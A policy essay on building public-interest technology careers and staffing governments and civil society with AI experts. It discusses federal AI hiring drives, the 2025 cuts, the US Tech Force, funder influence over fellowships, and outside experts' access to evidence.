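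Schneier's proposal depends on graduates taking public-interest jobs and staying in them, but there is very little evidence on whether they do. Lusk mentions a student-run clinic at Olin College that placed five students with public-interest organisations for a summer. FIU's *Public Interest Technology* reports that Florida International University certified its student fellows and sent them to work with local partners. New America's *Building Ethics in Public Interest Technology* concludes that such placements "demonstrate the viability" of a pipeline from universities into government and non-profits. The placements show that students can do the work for a while, but not that they will make careers of it.

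Siegel Family Endowment lists the signs of success that PIT-UN's leaders look for, such as new degrees, new partnerships and students who call themselves public-interest technologists and seek careers in the field. A university could show all of these even if none of its graduates were hired. Lusk also found that more members strongly agreed that their institution did a good job of encouraging careers in the private sector (50%) than in the public sector (38%).

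A survey of graduates could settle much of this, and members promised in 2019 to share data for the purpose. It would have to record:

- what each student did, since one lecture and a year in a clinic are different treatments;
- the employer, the actual duties and whether the post is permanent;
- who pays the salary, because a job that ends with a foundation's grant says little about demand;
- pay and student debt;
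- whether the graduate looked for a public-interest job and failed to get one.

The last item would help to show whether supply or demand is the tighter constraint. PIT-UN would need to ask again after three and five years, and to ask a comparison group too, ideally students who applied to an oversubscribed clinic and were not selected in a random draw. Otherwise it could not tell whether the training changed anyone's career or attracted people who already wanted that career. PIT-UN would also need to decide in advance which jobs to count. It treats work in private companies as part of the field, so if it reported only "public interest technology careers", it could group an engineer at an AI company with one at the company's regulator.

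Enrolment in American computer science programmes has been falling, though any effect on public-interest work can only be inferred. Fewer graduates could mean fewer recruits. But so few graduates now enter the field that a small rise in the share who choose it would make up for the loss, and a shortage of entry-level programming jobs may make government salaries more attractive. AI governance would suffer more if enrolment also fell in the research degrees that train people to examine AI systems.

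## Staffing governments and civil society with AI experts

At a White House event on public-interest technology in July 2024, public bodies and foundations announced new money for the field. New America's *Executive Branch Announces $100M in New Funding for Public Interest Technology* (2024) reports that nearly $100 million came from the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and several philanthropies together, although its title credits the whole sum to the government. The money was for research, courses, student support, partnerships and career pipelines, and the article doesn't mention AI. PIT-UN's Network Challenge was one of the recipients, but its entire 2024 round came to just over $1.3 million.

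By then the government had a separate campaign to hire AI experts. Because the campaign created jobs, it is a better test of Schneier's claim that the immediate problem is a lack of demand.

### Hiring straight into government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, launched a "National AI Talent Surge" across federal agencies. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), counts about 170 hires by the end of March 2024. Civilian agencies planned to add over 500 by September 2025 and said they needed at least 350 more. According to Lawfare, agencies had hired 250 people by October 2024.

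Two federal fellowship programmes, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps, received over 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in the two weeks after the order. They had 86 such roles to fill in 2024. This supports Schneier's view of the demand for these jobs, although it doesn't show how many applicants could do the work.

It is hard to tell how many of the 250 recruits could examine an AI system, because the task force also counted "AI-enabling" staff such as lawyers, programme managers and recruiters. Regulation was only one of the campaign's three purposes, alongside using AI in government and supporting research.

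Agencies advertised about 30% of the jobs under a direct-hire authority, which let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. They could also appoint temporary staff for up to four years. They had less freedom over pay, and the task force admitted that government could not match private salaries for technical work. Axios reported that an agency's chief AI officer could earn at most $212,100, while the median private-sector package for the same job was around $300,000.

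Jennifer Anastasoff, whose Tech Talent Project recruits for government, thinks pay is only part of the problem. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reports that she asked managers at a November 2026 conference whether they could hire a willing candidate within two months. Slow agencies lose people to employers who answer sooner. About 11,000 technologists have told her organisation they are interested in government work.

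### The cuts of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) soon began dismissing federal staff. Bennett (2025) reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that most of the AI recruits lost their jobs. DOGE took over the US Digital Service, which Schneier had wanted to expand, and closed 18F, another unit of government engineers. Angelica Quirarte had helped hire about 250 AI experts and resigned 23 days into the new administration. She estimated that 10% of those experts remained.

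Quirarte's figure is one former official's estimate, and some recruits from 2024 certainly stayed. Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, reported on a July 2026 graduation. Fellows serve two years, so that class must have joined in about mid-2024.

The AI recruits were easy to dismiss because they were new. Federal employees have weaker job protection during probation, which can last up to three years in some agencies, and some of the recruits had fixed-term appointments. This makes a hiring drive riskier than gradual recruitment, because most of its recruits are on probation at the same time. If an election falls within that period, the next administration can easily undo the whole effort.

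Some of the cuts fell on agencies that AI governance depends on. According to Lawfare, the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute. The federal cybersecurity agency lost nearly 40% of its workforce in 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A research group at the IRS reported losing 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, according to a government audit cited by MeriTalk. The IRS had 126 AI systems in use or development but no plan to fill the gaps in its staff's skills.

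The administration still wanted AI experts. In April 2025 its budget director told agencies to recruit people with experience building and running AI systems, and by November 2026 a Treasury unit was looking for new technical staff, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (2026). Deirdre Mulligan, who led AI policy work in the Biden White House, told Bennett that many people would now hesitate to work for the government.

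### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration's main attempt to rebuild is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025. It recruits mostly early-career engineers for up to two years, at salaries that Fortune (2025) put at $150,000 to $200,000. The goal for the first class was 1,000 people. OPM's director said that about 500 had started work by November 2026 (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

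Much of the delay came after candidates were selected. In May, OPM had hired roughly 200 people but only 10 had started, and in June only about 60 were at work. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote on LinkedIn that the rule giving veterans priority had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily put on leave over the post.

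The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis from early 2026, had predicted some of this. OPM finds and assesses candidates, but each agency has to hire its own fellows, get them security clearances and pay them. At the advertised salaries, a full class of 1,000 would cost $150 million to $200 million a year before benefits and equipment. The institute suggested that Congress fund these costs and that agencies let fellows start on interim clearances.

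The main federal routes differ in who employs the recruit and for how long:

| Route | Number of people | Length of post | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' own AI hiring | over 150 by March 2024 | permanent, or up to 4 years | the agency |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 34 planned for 2024 | 1 year | General Services Administration |
| US Digital Corps | 70 in 2024 | 2 years, leading to a permanent job | General Services Administration |
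| US Tech Force | about 500 by November 2026 | 1 to 2 years | the agency |

The Tech Force is much larger than the earlier fellowships, but it was designed to help agencies use AI and replace old computer systems. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the program's published list of projects did not include testing advanced models or monitoring their risks. The government could therefore fill all 1,000 places without hiring anyone who can check a developer's safety claims.

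### Using AI and checking it

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) shows why agencies need people who can do that checking. Forty-one agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Contractors worked on 72% of the systems in full use for which agencies reported who built them. Agencies must record how they test and monitor any system that is the main basis for important decisions, but over 85% of such systems in use lacked some of the required information. Neglect, as well as a shortage of staff, could explain some of these gaps.

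Brookings also counted job advertisements. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 federal technical listings since 2016 mentioned AI. In 2024, 318 listings did, but there were only 160 listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the report's publication in April 2026. Listings are a rough measure because an agency can hire several people from one advertisement, but they suggest that agencies were creating far fewer permanent AI posts while their use of AI grew.

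Brookings says slow hiring, low pay and poor promotion prospects make these posts hard to fill. It recommends employing permanent technical staff alongside the fixed-term recruits, because permanent staff know how an agency buys and runs its systems and stay when fellows leave. It also recommends giving technologists a promotion ladder and putting some of them in teams that write and enforce rules.

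The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models with its own technical staff. In December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do to a well-defended company. But OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute could say from its own experiments that the evidence supported that rating.

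The nearest American equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates the same kind of model. Placing Tech Force engineers there would do more for AI governance than having them build a chatbot for another agency, and would require the same recruitment process.

### Fellowships with outside money

A legislator or agency without the budget for an AI expert can host one whose salary someone else pays. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices for fixed terms. The Horizon Institute for Public Service does similar work for AI and other emerging technologies, and also places people in federal agencies. These placements let the host find out cheaply whether a technologist is useful.

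Interest in such programmes has grown quickly. The chief executive of NobleReach, a non-profit that connects young technologists with public service, said at the conference MeriTalk covered that it had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first class, 1,300 applicants for its second and 3,000 for its third. As with PIT-UN's graduates, how many stay in public service would be a better measure of success than how many apply.

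The main objection is that whoever pays for the expert gains influence over policy. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained about the Biden administration's use of AI advisers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes his concern that they were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders". Cruz named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz's philanthropy was an early funder of Horizon and had paid for much of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had ties to some of the officials.

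The Examiner, in an otherwise critical article, concedes that an official's ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated the official's opinions. Organisations that place fellows can add that the host office chooses its fellow and supervises the work. This is a fair answer to the charge that fellows take orders, but a weaker one to the worry about selection, because a funder that helps decide which kinds of expert enter the pool can affect the advice without instructing anyone. A funder worried about one danger from AI might pay for specialists in that danger, and an office with a single free expert would then get much of its advice on that subject.

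Disclosing who funds a fellow would help, provided the disclosure reaches the people who rely on the fellow's advice as well as the ethics office. Drawing the money from several funders with different views would also help. Hosts should keep fellows off decisions that affect their funders' finances.

Government programmes can have the same problem. Companies such as OpenAI, Palantir and xAI nominate some of the Tech Force's managers, who take unpaid leave or resign. They become federal employees, subject to conflict-of-interest law, but the programme expects them usually to be able to keep their right to shares they have yet to receive from their companies. The Institute for Law & AI warns that ethics officers may have to check each person's holdings against each project, and that the uncertainty could put off experienced candidates.

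### Posts in civil society

Non-profits can criticise both governments and AI companies, but they often struggle to use a technologist well. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington advocacy group, was doing technical work on internet standards by 2002. But in 2020 it decided to redesign its chief technology officer's job, which had developed without much planning. The new role was meant to involve the officer regularly in policy debates and let colleagues get technical advice before they took a position.

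That experience led to the study by Knodel and colleagues, who interviewed leaders of civil society organisations and held a roundtable with practitioners. Participants, who worked in North America and Western Europe, wanted better professional support, including more attention from funders, and a more connected community of peers. The researchers were technologists at CDT, so they knew the work well but also had an interest in more funding for the field. Their methods can identify problems in these jobs but can't measure how common those problems are.

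Knodel and colleagues also collect complaints from earlier research. In a 2013 Freedman Consulting report, a non-profit leader said that technologists were "pretty siloed off" once hired. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found in 2018 that organisations expected one person to handle everything from office computers to software development. Technologists could also be asked for facts but left out of the decisions that followed. Before hiring a technologist at all, an organisation short of money had to be persuaded to divert some from its main work.

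At the November 2026 conference, CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, said that CDT now puts technologists on its policy teams and also connects them with technical colleagues, so that they learn the policy questions and still have people who can check their technical work. A small housing charity cannot do this with one employee. It might do better to share an AI specialist with several similar groups, under a written agreement that keeps the specialist from being used for general IT support.

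Grants pay for much of this work, and a non-profit that depends on one funder for its only technologist can lose the post if that grant is not renewed. A funder that wants the post to last could pay for two or three years and reduce its share each year, but only if the organisation can realistically raise the rest.

### Access to the evidence

Experts also need data to examine. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, obtained internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

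Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's assessment is much stronger than an outsider's guess because METR saw the data. But a legislator's adviser with the same skills as METR's staff would have to take much of the published conclusion on trust.

The people who create a post should decide what the expert may see, who can refuse a request and what the expert may publish. Security clearances also matter, because an adviser without one may miss the meeting where officials discuss the results.

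### How a staff builds up

Suppose a government takes 30 fellows a year for one year each, and 10 from each class stay for three more years. Once the programme is running steadily, it has a staff of 60, half of them former fellows who stayed on. If everyone were paid $175,000 a year, the midpoint of the Tech Force's pay range, salaries would total $10.5 million a year. Even if a foundation paid for all the current fellows, the government would have to pay the other half.

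Keeping 15 of each class instead of 10 would raise the staff to 75 with no extra recruitment. If a new administration dismissed everyone who had stayed on, only the 30 first-year fellows would remain. With 10 staying from each later class, the experienced staff would number 10 after one year, 20 after two and the full 30 after three. If the dismissals made later fellows warier and only five stayed each year, the experienced staff would never exceed 15.

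### Signs that a post is failing

A grant-funded post is likely to end with the grant unless the host has budgeted for it well before the money runs out. The Presidential Management Fellows, a federal programme for graduates of many disciplines that ended in 2025, also struggled to turn fellowships into jobs. Over its last ten years, about half of the finalists never got a federal job, and the $8,000 fee for each hire seems to have discouraged agencies. Tech Force fellows have no promise of permanent work either. The Institute for Law & AI proposed letting them apply for ordinary federal jobs without competing against the public, and a House bill would speed up their move into permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

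A technologist's advice may also have no effect on decisions. A host can check for this by recording what its technologist recommended, who decided and what changed. When four states were reviewing who still qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, federal officials and US Digital Service engineers helped them fix the process. MeriTalk cites research estimating that automated renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points compared with other states, and that denials for procedural reasons fell by 8.3 points. Four states are a small sample, and the work was on delivering a service rather than regulating AI, but the technologists' effect was visible in what the agencies did. If nobody can name a decision that a fellow's briefings affected over a year, the host should change the job before hiring a successor.

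Experts who leave for the firms they oversaw are harder to judge. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* that the federal government's chief information officer went back to Palantir, a large government contractor, in 2026. Beaty's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) follows former Biden officials into the AI industry, but it comes from a group that campaigns against such moves and covers officials in general, not technologists specifically. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study of 27 former officers published in October 2026, found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. That suggests few of them used it to change careers, though officers who came from industry and returned there would also fit the pattern.

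Schneier wants people to move between sectors as lawyers do, so some departures from government are what he hoped for. A departure is worrying when the official had power over the future employer, so an agency should record which companies each expert dealt with and where the expert went next. It could then require a waiting period only for experts joining companies they had dealt with. A ban on working anywhere in the AI industry would protect independence more fully, but few people with the right skills would then take the government job.
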